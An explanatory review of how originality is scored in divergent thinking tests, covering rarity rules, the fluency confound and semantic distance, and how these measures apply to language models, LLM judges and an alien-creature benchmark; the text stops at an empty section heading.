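# Measuring novelty and open-endedness in AI systems against reference populations

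## How is originality scored by comparing answers with a population?

Psychologists usually score the originality of an idea by its rarity. They put one question to many people, count how many gave each answer, and credit the answers that few people gave. The people whose answers are counted form the reference population, which testers call the norm group. American psychologists developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s for creativity tests. AI researchers have since adopted it to study whether a language model's answers are new, how much they differ from one another, and whether a system keeps producing new things as it runs. Their reference population may consist of people, other models, existing text, or the system's own earlier output.

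These tests measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to a question with no single right answer. The best known is the Alternative Uses Task, in which a person lists unusual uses for a common object such as a brick or a paperclip. *A systematic quantitative review of divergent thinking assessments* (2026), which covers 451 studies, found that researchers use this task more than any other divergent thinking task and commonly allow two to three minutes for it.

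A list of uses for an object can yield four classic scores: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. *Scoring divergent thinking tests* (Reiter-Palmon, Forthmann and Barbot, 2019) reviews the many ways of computing them, and its online supplement works through an invented example of 13 uses for a cardboard box. Two of the answers don't count, because "growing vegetables in it" repeats an earlier answer, "flowerpot", and "feed the box to your car" is not a valid use. Fluency is the number of valid answers, here 11. Flexibility is the number of categories they fall into, such as furniture, games and transport, here seven. Originality depends on how many other people had the same idea. In an assumed sample of 143 people, three of the 11 answers came from this person alone. Elaboration, which the example doesn't score, is the amount of detail in an answer. "Sieve, when drilling holes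 in it" is more elaborate than "sieve".

### From Guilford to Torrance

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford started this research in 1950 with his presidential address to the American Psychological Association. Kimball (1987), in *An Analysis of the Validity of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*, traces most later work on creativity to that address. Guilford complained that there was little research and offered hypotheses to test, but prescribed no method. He could not think of a suitable instrument without "completion tests of some kind", according to the profile *Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan* (2022).

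Guilford's later theory of the intellect crossed five mental operations with four kinds of content and six kinds of product, giving 120 separate abilities. One of the operations, divergent production, covered 24 of these abilities, and Guilford compiled tests to measure them. One test asked for unusual uses of things like newspapers and tires. He and three colleagues wrote a revised version called Alternate Uses, which carries a 1960 copyright, according to Macmillan's *Instructions for Guilford’s Alternate Uses Task*.

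Guilford treated originality as broader than rarity. In a 1953 paper, he, Robert Wilson and Paul Christensen treated an original idea as one that is uncommon, remote or clever, and many of his studies relied on judges to rate answers for such qualities. Researchers now measure the three qualities separately. They count how often each answer occurs to measure uncommonness, use numerical models of meaning to measure remoteness, and still rely on judges to rate cleverness.

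Counting became a standard method through Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan, whose 1965 book *Modes of Thinking in Young Children* asked whether creativity differs from intelligence. Earlier attempts to separate the two had failed, Wallach (1980) later explained, because researchers had put too many different abilities under the heading of creativity, some of which overlap with intelligence, and had measured them under exam conditions. He and Kogan narrowed the matter to two things, how readily a child's ideas flow and how many of them are unique, and gave the tasks to 151 children as relaxed games. The correlation between divergent thinking and intelligence came out at only .09, according to Silvia (2013), who calls the work a touchstone of the field. (The games turned out not to matter. Later work, Wallach wrote, found the same independence from intelligence under test conditions.)

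E. Paul Torrance built the approach into a commercial product, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which schools still use to select pupils for gifted programmes. The verbal form includes an unusual-uses activity taken from Guilford and is scored for fluency, flexibility and originality. The publisher, STS, offers this form for first graders through adults. Scorers assess elaboration only in the drawing tasks, by counting the details a person adds to the basic picture.

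Torrance also changed where the counts come from. Wallach and Kogan compared each child with the other children in the same study, so each study had its own reference population. A Torrance scorer instead looks up each answer in a manual. The manual Kimball used was based on answers from 500 students, from kindergarten to college, and everyone who took the test was compared with them. This makes scores from different schools comparable, but it ties them to what those students wrote some years earlier. Rare answers can become common over time. Poking a paperclip into a smartphone to change its card was an uncommon use around 2010 but one of the most common a decade later.

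### The rarity rules

Scorers start the same way whichever rule they follow. They strike out invalid answers and decide which differently worded answers count as the same idea. Then they draw up a table with one row for each answer and one column for each person, and enter a 1 where the person gave the answer and a 0 where not. Adding up a column gives that person's fluency. Adding up a row gives n, the number of people who gave the answer, and dividing by the number of people in the sample, N, gives the answer's relative frequency:

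f = n / N

The rules part ways over what to do with f.

Wallach and Kogan's rule, uniqueness scoring, is the strictest. An answer earns one point if nobody else in the sample gave it (n = 1) and zero otherwise, so two people who think of the same brilliant use both get nothing for it.

Threshold scoring is less strict. An answer earns a point if f is below a fixed limit, often 5%, so a few people can give the same answer and all get credit. Some researchers use several limits and award more points for rarer answers. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) scored uses for objects such as a rubber band. They gave no points for a use that more than 10% of their sample named (tying up hair), one point for between 3 and 10% (as a string), two for between 1 and 3% (as a tourniquet) and three for below 1% (as dental floss).

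Researchers can also score originality without cutoffs by giving each answer the weight 1 − f, where f is the fraction of the sample that gave it. An answer that everyone gave has a weight of 0, and one that a quarter of the sample gave has a weight of .75.

The last rule uses lists of common answers in Torrance's manual, so scorers don't need to count answers on the day of the test. A valid answer earns a point if it is not on the list. *Applying Automated Originality Scoring to the Verbal Form of Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking* (Acar, Berthiaume and colleagues, 2021) gives examples for the cardboard box. "Animal house" and "throw away" are on the list and earn 0, while "shield" is not and earns 1. An older edition of the manual used graded weights instead. Kimball reproduces them as 0 points for an answer with a frequency of 5% or more, 1 point for 2 to 4.99%, and 2 points for below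 2%.

Five of the cardboard-box answers, with the frequencies assumed in the supplement, show how the same count can get different scores under different rules. The graded column follows a scheme by the psychologist Arthur Cropley, with limits at 15, 5, 3 and 1%.

| Answer | f | Uniqueness | 5% threshold | Cropley's grades | 1 − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | .203 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .797 |
| Flowerpot | .105 | 0 | 0 | 1 | .895 |
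| Lampshade | .049 | 0 | 1 | 2 | .951 |
| Sled | .028 | 0 | 1 | 3 | .972 |
| Sieve, with holes drilled | .007 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .993 |

The lampshade passes the 5% limit because seven of the 143 people thought of it; if eight had, it would have scored nothing. The weights in the last column, 1 − f, have no such cutoff, but in a large sample nearly all of them fall just below 1, so an answer that seven people gave scores almost as much as one that nobody else gave. Cropley's grades give the sieve twice the score of the lampshade, while 1 − f gives it only about 4% more.

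Originality scores also depend on whether an answer's frequency is calculated as a share of all answers or a share of people. Kimball gave the Torrance tests to 120 interior design students and drew up a new scoring guide from their answers, using shares of all answers and keeping the older manual's weights. "Take a bath" came up 16 times among the 1,300 answers to one question, or 1.2%, which earns the full 2 points. If 16 different students wrote it, however, 13% of the 119 students with a scorable test gave that answer, and it should earn 0. Under Kimball's method, an answer lost all credit only when more than half the class gave it. Average originality rose in four of the five activities under the new guide, including from 20.5 to 34.3 for unusual uses, and some of that rise probably comes from dividing by the number of answers rather than from the students' answers themselves.

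### Four people and a knife

Forthmann, Paek and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*, illustrate the counting with four imaginary people who list uses for a knife. All four write "weapon". Persons 2 and 3 also write "dart", Persons 1 and 3 write "screwdriver", and Persons 1 and 4 write "stirring coffee". Only Person 4 writes "cake server". The relative frequencies are therefore 1.00 for "weapon", .25 for "cake server" and .50 for each of the other three answers.

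Person 4's three answers weigh 0, .75 and .50 under the 1 − f rule, and their average is .42. The same arithmetic for the others, and for the other rules, gives this:

| Rule | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, for comparison | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Uniqueness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-answer list with only "weapon" on it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
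| 1 − f, averaged | .33 | .25 | .33 | .42 |
| 1 − f, added up | 1.00 | .50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Uniqueness scoring ranks Person 4 as the most original and ties the other three, while the common-answer list ranks Person 2 as the least original and ties the rest. The 5% rule cannot separate people in a group of four, because every answer has a frequency of at least 25%. Even a unique answer falls below 5% only when the group has at least 21 people. Only the two 1 − f scores separate people into three ranks.

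So far the rules have differed only over ties, but a small change to the example makes them rank people in opposite orders. Suppose Person 2 had written only "dart" and not "weapon". Three of the four people would then have given "weapon", so its weight would be .25 instead of 0. Averaging the weights gives Person 2 a score of .50, level with Person 4 and ahead of Persons 1 and 3, who have .42. Adding the weights puts Person 2 last, with .50 against 1.25 for Persons 1 and 3. The common-answer list also puts Person 2 behind them, with one point to their two.

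The averages of the other three also rose, Person 1's from .33 to .42, even though their answers stayed the same. A rarity score depends on both the answer and the population it is compared with.

The choice between adding and averaging points also has large effects, because a sum tends to grow with every further answer, good or bad. Researchers call this the fluency confound. Averaging avoids it but rewards people for holding back their ordinary ideas, as Person 2 did, so some researchers score only a person's best few answers. Forthmann (2025), in *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*, found that such alternatives weaken the confound, and that at least three answers per person are needed for decent reliability.

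In real data, the scoring rules differ mainly in how much information they keep. Forthmann, Paek and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 202 people who had listed uses for a paperclip, a garbage bag and a rope. The 4,656 answers contained 900 different ideas, 379 of which occurred only once. Uniqueness scoring would thus have given a point to about 8% of the answers and discarded any information in the other 92%. A 5% threshold would have given credit to any idea that at most ten people had.

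### Human ratings and semantic distance

Rarity is only one of Guilford's three signs of originality, and researchers often use "originality" for scores from other ways of judging answers too. Different methods can produce sharply different results.

The older alternative is to have people rate the answers. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009), in *A snapshot of creativity*, had three research assistants rate every use that 226 students gave for a brick and a knife, on a scale from 1 ("not at all creative") to 5 ("very creative"), with Guilford's criteria of uncommon, remote and clever as guidelines. This took 9,672 ratings. They then had raters read each person's whole list and give it a single score, which took 1,356 ratings, but these scores were less closely related to the students' personality and artistic training.

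A rater can reject a bad answer that a count would credit for being rare. Silvia and colleagues mention a unique answer that read, in part, "You know, that thing that hangs on a tree trunk." Under the uniqueness rule, it earns a point unless someone removes it first. A rater also compares answers with a population of sorts, a personal sense of what most people would say, but nobody can inspect or count that population.

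Seeing how often an answer occurs may mislead raters. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) used a five-point scale from "very obvious/ordinary use" to "very imaginative/re-contextualized use" and deliberately avoided the word "common". Many people suggest decorating a brick or making art with it. A rater who has just read that idea twenty times may give it a low score for being common, even though it is a different sort of idea from building a wall.

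Software can now imitate human raters, which reduces the work of scoring, but the scores still don't measure rarity. In *Automated Graphic Divergent Thinking Assessment*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on novelty ratings of drawings that Chinese high-school students had made from a pentagon. The method never counts how many students drew the same thing. The network's scores correlated with the raters' at .81 in the data used to build it and at .56 on 100 further drawings.

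The newer alternative is semantic distance, which is how far apart two words or texts lie in a numerical model of meaning. A program builds the model from a very large body of text by assigning each word a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers take 1 minus the cosine as the distance. To score an answer in the Alternative Uses Task, they measure the distance between the object and the proposed use.

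Olson and colleagues designed a test for which distance is the natural score. Their Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that have as little as possible to do with one another, whichever sense of each word one takes. Proper names and technical terms do not count. The program keeps the first seven valid words, which allows for a few mistakes, and averages the distances between all 21 pairs:

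score = 100 × (1/21) × Σ [1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)]

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors of two of the seven words, and the sum runs over the 21 pairs. A person who wrote arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg and body scored 50. The words bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes and tree scored 78, which is about average, and hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin scored 95. The highest possible score for seven words is about 117, because their 21 cosines can never add up to less than −3.5. Olson and colleagues give 200 as the theoretical maximum, but only a single pair of words could reach it. In practice scores almost never pass 100.

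That formula doesn't use other test-takers' answers. If everyone in a study wrote hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin, they would all score 95, while any rarity rule that counted those people would give them all 0. Olson and colleagues consider this a strength because it lets them compare samples from different countries on one scale. The score depends on the model of word meaning and the text used to build it, in their case billions of web pages. People wrote those pages too, but the model captures which words tend to appear together, not how many people would give a certain answer to a certain question.

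Rarity and semantic distance disagree in the cardboard-box example. "Tool to measure a room" is unique in the assumed sample and has the highest rating, 5 out of 5, but it also has the smallest semantic distance from the box, .747, presumably because boxes, rooms and measuring appear in similar kinds of text. "Chair", which one person in five thought of and which has a rating of 2, is further away at .910. The answers and counts are made up, but real data show a similar disagreement. In two samples of Australian students, Olson and colleagues found a correlation of .32 between scores on the Divergent Association Task and rarity scores on the Alternative Uses Task. The two scores are somewhat related, though part of the gap must come from differences between the tasks.

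### From people to AI systems

AI researchers have borrowed all three measures. They give a language model the Alternative Uses Task or the Divergent Association Task, or ask it for stories or research ideas. Then they measure how rare its answers are, have people or another model rate them, or compute distances. But a person usually takes such a test once, whereas a model can answer the same prompt a thousand times and an automated system can run for weeks. Novelty in a machine can therefore mean several things that hardly differ when testing people.

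The rarity rules measure the novelty of one answer by how few members of the reference population gave it. Output diversity is how much a system's answers differ from one another when the same prompt is repeated, so it needs no outside population. A model that answered "cake server" every time it was asked for a use for a knife would look original beside the four people above, but its output diversity would be zero. Another model might give a hundred different uses that are all familiar to most people, and have high diversity but little novelty. Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. The comparison therefore has to include what the system has already produced, and that record grows with every step. A system that produced rare and varied ideas on its first day and only repeated them afterward would not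 be open-ended.

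## Why does giving more or longer answers raise an originality score?

Most originality scores add up points across answers, so people who give more answers tend to score higher. This is called the fluency confound. Suppose two people list uses for a brick, and each answer from either person has a 5% chance of counting as rare. If one gives 5 answers and the other gives 20, the second earns four times as many points on average, even though they are equally original. Longer answers also tend to score higher because they have room for more unusual details. These effects matter a great deal for language models, which usually write more than people do.

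### How extra answers turn into points

Suppose each rare answer earns one point, and every answer has the same chance p of being rare. A person who gives n answers then earns np points on average. With p = 0.05, that is 0.25 points for 5 answers and 1 point for 20. This value of p is realistic, since about 8% of the paperclip, garbage-bag and rope answers that Forthmann, Paek and colleagues reanalysed were unique.

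The chance of having at least one rare answer rises too. Each answer is common with probability 1 − p, so if the answers are independent, all n of them are common with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

P(at least one rare answer) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This comes to 23% for 5 answers and 64% for 20.

The same model predicts how closely originality and fluency would correlate in a group where nobody is more original than anybody else. Let the number of answers have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ across the group. The covariance between points and answers is then pσ². The variance of the points is p²σ² + p(1 − p)μ, where the first term comes from differences in fluency and the second from luck. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

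r = σ / √(σ² + μ(1 − p)/p)

Suppose students in a class give 10 answers on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and answers earn originality points at random. If 5% of answers earn a point, the correlation (r) between the number of answers and the originality score is only .34, because points are so scarce that differences in score are mostly due to luck. If 60% earn a point, r is .89. A lenient rule can therefore produce a very high correlation even when the scores hold no information about originality. Torrance's rule is lenient because it credits any valid answer missing from a list of common ones.

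In practice p is not constant. People tend to give their obvious ideas first, and Barbot (2018), in *The Dynamics of Creative Ideation*, reviews studies in which answers came more slowly but grew more original as people went on. The twentieth answer then adds more to the score than the first, and fluent people gain even more than np. The opposite can happen with mathematics problems, where a child asked for sums that make ten can write 1 + 9, 2 + 8, 3 + 7 and so on without having a new idea. Bahar, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving*, cite earlier studies in which some students wrote long lists of such minor variations and others wrote a few highly inventive solutions. They conclude that the usual link between fluency and originality does not reliably hold in mathematics.

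### Correlations of about .90

Psychologists have known about this problem for more than fifty years. In 1970, Clark and Mirels described fluency, the number of answers a person gives, as a pervasive element in the measurement of creativity. Hocevar argued in 1979 that it confounds the measurement of originality. Pellegrino, Saretzki and Benedek still cite the 1970 paper when they object to adding up scores in *Controlling Rater Effects in Divergent Thinking Assessment* (2025).

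The correlations are very high. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *Rejoinder*, cite a median of .88 between originality and fluency in the norms for Torrance's verbal tests, and about .90 in large samples generally, including Wallach and Kogan's children. Barbot puts typical values lower but still often above .80. At .88, fluency accounts for 77% of the variance in originality scores, and part of the remaining 23% is measurement error. Silvia and colleagues regard the two scores as interchangeable. (In a later paper Silvia called it a worse fault that rarity scores depend on who else is in the sample, and how many.)

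Silvia and several co-authors proposed in a psychology journal that raters should judge people's answers, and *Rejoinder* is their reply to other creativity researchers who responded. One of these, Kyung Hee Kim, defended the Torrance tests, which tell people to be creative and score originality against a fixed list, so the standard does not shift with sample size. Some of the drawing tasks also hold the number of answers constant. Silvia and colleagues accepted these as strengths but denied that the drawing tasks could make up for the verbal ones. Scores on the two correlate at only .36, so they probably measure different things. Kim also pointed out that uniqueness was highly correlated with fluency, the number of answers a person gives, in Silvia and colleagues' own first study. They agreed and called this further evidence of the problem.

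Torrance and others argued that creative people do produce more ideas. On their view, the correlation between the number of ideas and their originality is real, and removing it discards part of creativity. Silvia and colleagues called this argument an admission of "psychometric defeat", because making it means conceding that the test cannot measure the two separately.

Research on scientists gives the defence some support. *On the Conceptual Overlap between the Fluency Contamination Effect in Divergent Thinking* (Forthmann, Szardenings and Dumas, 2020) connects the confound with the equal odds baseline, a model in which the quality of a scientist's output is a linear function of its quantity. This is the same as the np formula, with papers in place of uses for a brick, and it also predicts strong correlations between quantity and quality. A total is a sensible way to measure who will have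 the most good ideas over a career, but it doesn't need a separate name from fluency. A school that selects children on both fluency and originality is mostly counting the same evidence twice.

Fluency is also a poor measure of how readily ideas come, because it depends partly on how fast a person writes or draws. Barbot illustrates this with two people who each turn the same abstract shape into a doodle. One thinks of a mushroom after 14 seconds and finishes drawing it at 23 seconds. The other thinks of "singing in the rain" after 10 seconds but finishes at 48 seconds, because it is harder to draw. At those rates, the first person would produce about 26 doodles in ten minutes and the second about 12, so the slower thinker would get the higher fluency score.

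Mark Runco's more technical reply defended threshold scoring and argued that originality scores contain reliable information even after a researcher controls for fluency. Silvia and colleagues answered that a threshold does not address the confound, since each further answer is another chance to pass it. They partly agreed with his second point, because ratings of quality had shown strong effects in their own studies after they controlled for fluency, but few earlier studies had found more than small effects. They wanted a meta-analysis to settle the question.

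### What each correction costs

The obvious correction is to divide by fluency. *Entropic Movement Complexity Reflects Subjective Creativity Rankings of Visualized Hand Motion Trajectories*, a study of hand movements, uses two common versions. The percentage score is the share of valid answers that are uncommon, which in this study means that fewer than 20% of the sample gave them. Mean originality is the average of the 1 − f weights.

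Both versions reward people for leaving out their ordinary ideas, as in the knife example. They are also noisy for people who give few answers. If 20% of a person's ideas are truly rare, the standard error of the percentage is 18 percentage points with 5 answers and 9 with 20. People with short lists will therefore be overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of a ranking, partly by luck.

Dividing a person's total points by their number of answers can itself create a correlation between the score and fluency, unless points grow in proportion to answers. Forthmann, Szardenings and Holling (2018), in *Understanding the confounding effect of fluency in divergent thinking scores*, revisited average scores to quantify this "artifactual correlation", which comes from the arithmetic rather than the people. Suppose everyone in a group earns two points, however many answers they give. Totals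 are then unrelated to fluency, but a person with 4 answers averages .50 and a person with 20 averages .10, so averages fall as fluency rises.

Researchers can check this by working out how strongly totals should correlate with fluency if averages and fluency were independent:

expected r = (mean total ÷ mean fluency) × (SD of fluency ÷ SD of total)

*Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores* applied the formula to flexibility and elaboration scores. In a verbal test, it gave 1.14 for flexibility and 1.10 for elaboration, and in a drawing test it gave 1.06 for elaboration. The study takes values above 1 as a sign that the scores overlap with fluency. Such values also show that the assumption of independence fails, since no real correlation can exceed 1. Total scores must have risen less than proportionally with the number of answers, which makes sense for flexibility because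 a person soon runs out of new categories. Dividing these totals by fluency would therefore have penalised the most fluent people.

Statistically controlling for fluency removes the part of each originality score that fluency predicts. When the two correlate at .90, only 19% of the variance in originality remains, including measurement error, and Silvia and colleagues think that is too little to work with. If Torrance was right about creative people, the method also removes part of what it should measure.

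A cleaner solution is to ask everybody for the same number of answers. Barbot proposes a test in which people give one original use for each of, say, 20 objects, at their own pace. A computer records how long they think before typing, and this time replaces the number of answers as the measure of fluency. The design also helps with the problem that a person may do well with a brick and badly with a newspaper. Fluency on one object often correlates at only .30 to .40 with fluency on another. Critics object that a test with one answer per object is no longer open-ended and can't show how someone moves from a first idea to a fifth.

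The last correction is to let people give a long list but rate only their best answers. Silvia and colleagues favour a version called Top Two, whose scores have modest and sometimes negative correlations with fluency. If people choose their own two best answers, the score also depends on how well they judge their ideas. In the cardboard-box example from the supplement to *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, the imaginary test-taker picks the tool to measure a room, which nobody else thought of, and the flowerpot, which 15 of the 143 people thought of, so the sieve doesn't count even though it was also unique.

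If the raters pick the best answers instead, part of the confound returns, because the highest of several random draws tends to rise with the number of draws. For ratings that follow a normal curve, the best of 5 answers is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the person's mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. If someone gives only three answers, their "best five" score is the average of all three. Counting more answers makes the score more reliable but includes weaker ones. Saretzki and colleagues compared scoring methods on 300 people in *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*. Best-three scores and single ratings of the whole list agreed most closely with other signs of creativity, such as creative behaviour in daily life.

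### Drawing more samples from a model

Time and fatigue limit how many answers (n) a person gives, but a language model can give almost any number, within the experimenter's patience and budget.

In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to 81 Italian psychology students and ChatGPT-4o. The students had three minutes each to name uses for a shoe and for a fork, and the model did the same task in 81 separate chats. The students averaged 15.6 ideas and the model 43.8. If every idea had a 5% chance of being rare, summed scoring would give a student 0.8 points and a chat 2.2, even though their ideas would be equally original. The chance of at least one rare idea would be 55% for the student and 89% for the chat.

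Averaging over answers removes this advantage, but AI developers often have a good reason not to average. In best-of-n selection, a program generates n answers, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If scores follow a normal curve, that answer is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the model's mean for n = 10 and 2.5 above it for n = 100. The gain is smaller if the model repeats itself, because duplicates add no new ideas to choose from. If the same judge also supplies the final score, the winner will tend to be an answer that the judge overrated.

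The number of answers a model discards matters a lot when comparing it with people, though it may not matter to a user who wants one good idea. If a model's best of 100 answers is compared with each person's only answer, the model has had 100 attempts to each person's one. A fair test would at least let people write several answers and choose one.

### Longer answers and automatic judges

Even when each side gives only one answer, the answers can differ in length. Beaty et al. (2022) note that detail distorts semantic distance scores, because the program computes the distance from all the words in an answer. "Sieve" and "sieve, when drilling holes in it" express the same idea but get different scores.

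Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. Domanti and colleagues had two trained people rate each of the 4,813 valid answers from their students and chats for originality, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then obtained ratings from OCSAI and CLAUS, two language models that researchers have trained further on human ratings of such answers, and from ChatGPT-4o itself. Afterwards they cut every answer down to its core idea and ran all three systems again. The table gives the average ratings, with the students split into a more and a less original half.

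| Rater | Text | ChatGPT-4o's answers | Less original students | More original students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Full answer | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

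With the full answers, all three systems rated ChatGPT-4o above even the more original students, whereas the human raters put it between the more and less original students. With the core ideas alone, all three rated the more original students higher, though OCSAI did so only marginally. ChatGPT-4o's ratings of its own answers changed the most, falling by 1.43 points, while its ratings of the students fell by about 0.3. Its apparent preference for its own ideas was therefore largely due to their length.

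The split makes the reversal look larger than it is. Domanti and colleagues split the students by each rater's own scores, so the higher-scoring half of the students is compared with all of the chats. If the two halves gave about the same number of answers, the students as a whole averaged about 2.63 for core ideas under OCSAI, still below ChatGPT-4o's 2.77. Under CLAUS the two sides were level, and with ChatGPT-4o as the rater the students led by about a third of a point.

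This may explain why earlier results conflict. Domanti and colleagues describe a study by Tang and others in which OCSAI overrated ideas people wrote with ChatGPT, and correcting for the number of characters removed much of the advantage. Arora and others also kept only core ideas, yet OCSAI still scored three AI models above people, which agrees with the undivided OCSAI figures here. Length seems to account for part of the lead under OCSAI and all of it under the other two judges.

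Cutting an answer to its core can also remove real originality. One of the AI answers in Arora's study turns a shoe into a "Portable Zen Garden" with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake. Cutting keeps the name, but an answer that described the same garden without naming it might be reduced to "put sand in it". Human raters have not yet scored the shortened answers from the shoe and fork tasks, so it is hard to know how much real originality the cut removed. The human ratings of the full answers don't help much, because more than nine in ten were 2 or lower.

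### AlienBench

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) deliberately built length into the *AlienBench* score. Their test comes from a 1994 experiment in which the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine an animal on another planet. Most of the creatures had legs, a symmetrical body and other features of animals on Earth, even when professional science-fiction writers invented them.

In AlienBench, three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) read each description of a creature and judge ten features: symmetry, sense organs, locomotion, body plan, skin or covering, reproduction, metabolism, communication, habitat and cognition. A feature scores 1 if it differs in kind from what is typical on Earth, and 0 if it does not or if the description never mentions it. For locomotion, a six-legged creature scores 0 because it still walks, while one that rolls scores 1.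 The total, averaged over the three judges, runs from 0 to 10.

The reference here is a fixed list of defaults, so the score does not count how many others had the same idea. A thousand identical rolling creatures would all earn the point for locomotion. The confound comes back through the zero for unmentioned features. If mᵢ is the chance that a description mentions feature i, and dᵢ is the chance that the feature departs from Earth when it does appear, then

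expected score = Σ mᵢdᵢ

A longer description raises mᵢ. The score goes up even if every dᵢ stays the same, just as np goes up with n.

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen tested ten models with six prompts and 30 descriptions per prompt. The baseline prompt asks the model to describe a creature on an alien planet in detail. Of the other five, one asks for a creature as different from Earth's as possible, one asks for a fuller account of its biology, and three ask for a creature suited to darkness, high gravity or oceans of ammonia. The table gives the averages over all six prompts, the number of departures per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the score on the baseline prompt, which 100 people also answered.

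| Writer | Overall score | Per 100 tokens | Baseline prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.55 | 0.36 | 6.88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5.42 | 0.60 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.41 | 0.15 | 5.16 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.23 | 0.16 | 4.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.14 | 0.16 | 4.26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.97 | 0.09 | 3.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.84 | 0.60 | 3.99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.72 | 0.19 | 3.20 |
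| GPT-6 Astra | 4.36 | 0.43 | 3.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.28 | 0.30 | 2.16 |
| People | – | – | 1.93 |

Raw and length-adjusted originality scores rank the models in almost unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of about zero. Adjusting for length moves GPT-6 Astra from ninth place to third and Mistral Large 4 from third to ninth. Two sample descriptions show why. GPT-6 Astra's description of the "lanternback", a grazing animal with six legs and a glass shell, is 785 tokens long and scores 2.67. Ministral's description of the "Veyth'zun", which drifts through floating crystal caverns, is 1,893 tokens long and scores 6.00. Their scores per 100 tokens are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.32.

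The score per 100 tokens is no fairer as a ranking. It has the faults of any average, and the limit of ten features makes them worse, because a long description eventually has no more points to earn. A description as short as "A cloud that rolls" would beat every model in the table. The score also counts completion tokens, which normally include the hidden reasoning a model does before it writes. DeepSeek's figures imply more than 5,000 tokens per description, which suggests that hidden reasoning lowered some models' scores. A better correction would divide the departures by the number of features a description mentions. The judges already record what each creature has for each feature, so the published data may be enough to try this.

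Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen defend mixing originality with length in a score as realistic, since people also decide how much effort to put into a text, and readers get the whole text. Torrance defended fluency in much the same way. This argument is reasonable for judging a finished text, but it means a high score can't establish that a model's ideas are stranger, only that its descriptions contain a larger number of strange things.

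The design avoids one source of inflation by averaging the 30 descriptions for each prompt. Drawing more of them would make a model's score more precise but no higher. Keeping only the best description would raise the score. GPT-6 Astra's baseline scores have a standard deviation of 1.04, so its best description out of five would score about 4.3, the same as Claude Opus 5.5's average.

All ten models beat the human average on the baseline prompt, but length makes this hard to interpret. The participants were paid crowd workers who had to write at least 100 words and took a median of 11 minutes. If they stayed close to the minimum, they produced about 1.5 departures per 100 tokens, more than twice the rate of any model. Their rate would be as low as 0.60 only if they averaged about 240 words.

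The features on which people scored lowest fit this explanation. The instructions suggested that they describe the creature's body, how it moves and how it senses its surroundings. Sense organs differed from those on Earth in 48% of their descriptions, but reproduction, communication and cognition did so in only 5 to 7%. Many people probably never mentioned these three features, and the rule scores an unmentioned feature as zero. The models may also have an advantage because their training data includes science fiction and perhaps accounts of Ward's experiment. The smallest gap between people and a model is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the human mean (1.57 to 2.31) includes GPT-6 Luna's 2.16.

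Small changes in a prompt's wording change the scores about as much as the choice of model does. Asking for a creature as different as possible from any on Earth raised GPT-6 Luna's score from 2.16 to 8.82, and every other model's to at least 8.68. Asking for full detail, including biology, raised the average across models from 4.10 to 5.08, though that prompt also directs the models' attention to the features that earn points.

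Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen also tried five rewordings that were meant to leave the task unchanged, collecting ten descriptions per model for each. The prompt "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" raised every model's score, including DeepSeek's from 3.18 to 6.83. A model's score typically differed by 1.2 points between any two wordings, and the median rank correlation was .75. Only one of the 15 pairs of wordings reached the .90 they had set as the standard for a stable ranking, so they advise against comparing scores from different wordings. GPT-6 Luna scored 1.80 when the prompt used "envision" and "alien world", which is below the human average of 1.93, but no person answered that version.

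## How large must the reference sample be, and which answers count as the same?

Rarity scoring needs a few hundred people to estimate dependably how common a single answer is in the population, and a typical study has only 100 to 200. If 1% of all adults would think of using a brick as a drum, a sample of 200 will contain two such people on average, but about one sample in seven will contain none and another one in seven will contain four or more. The estimate also depends on whether "drum" and "percussion instrument" count as the same answer, which someone has to decide before counting.

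### The large-sample penalty

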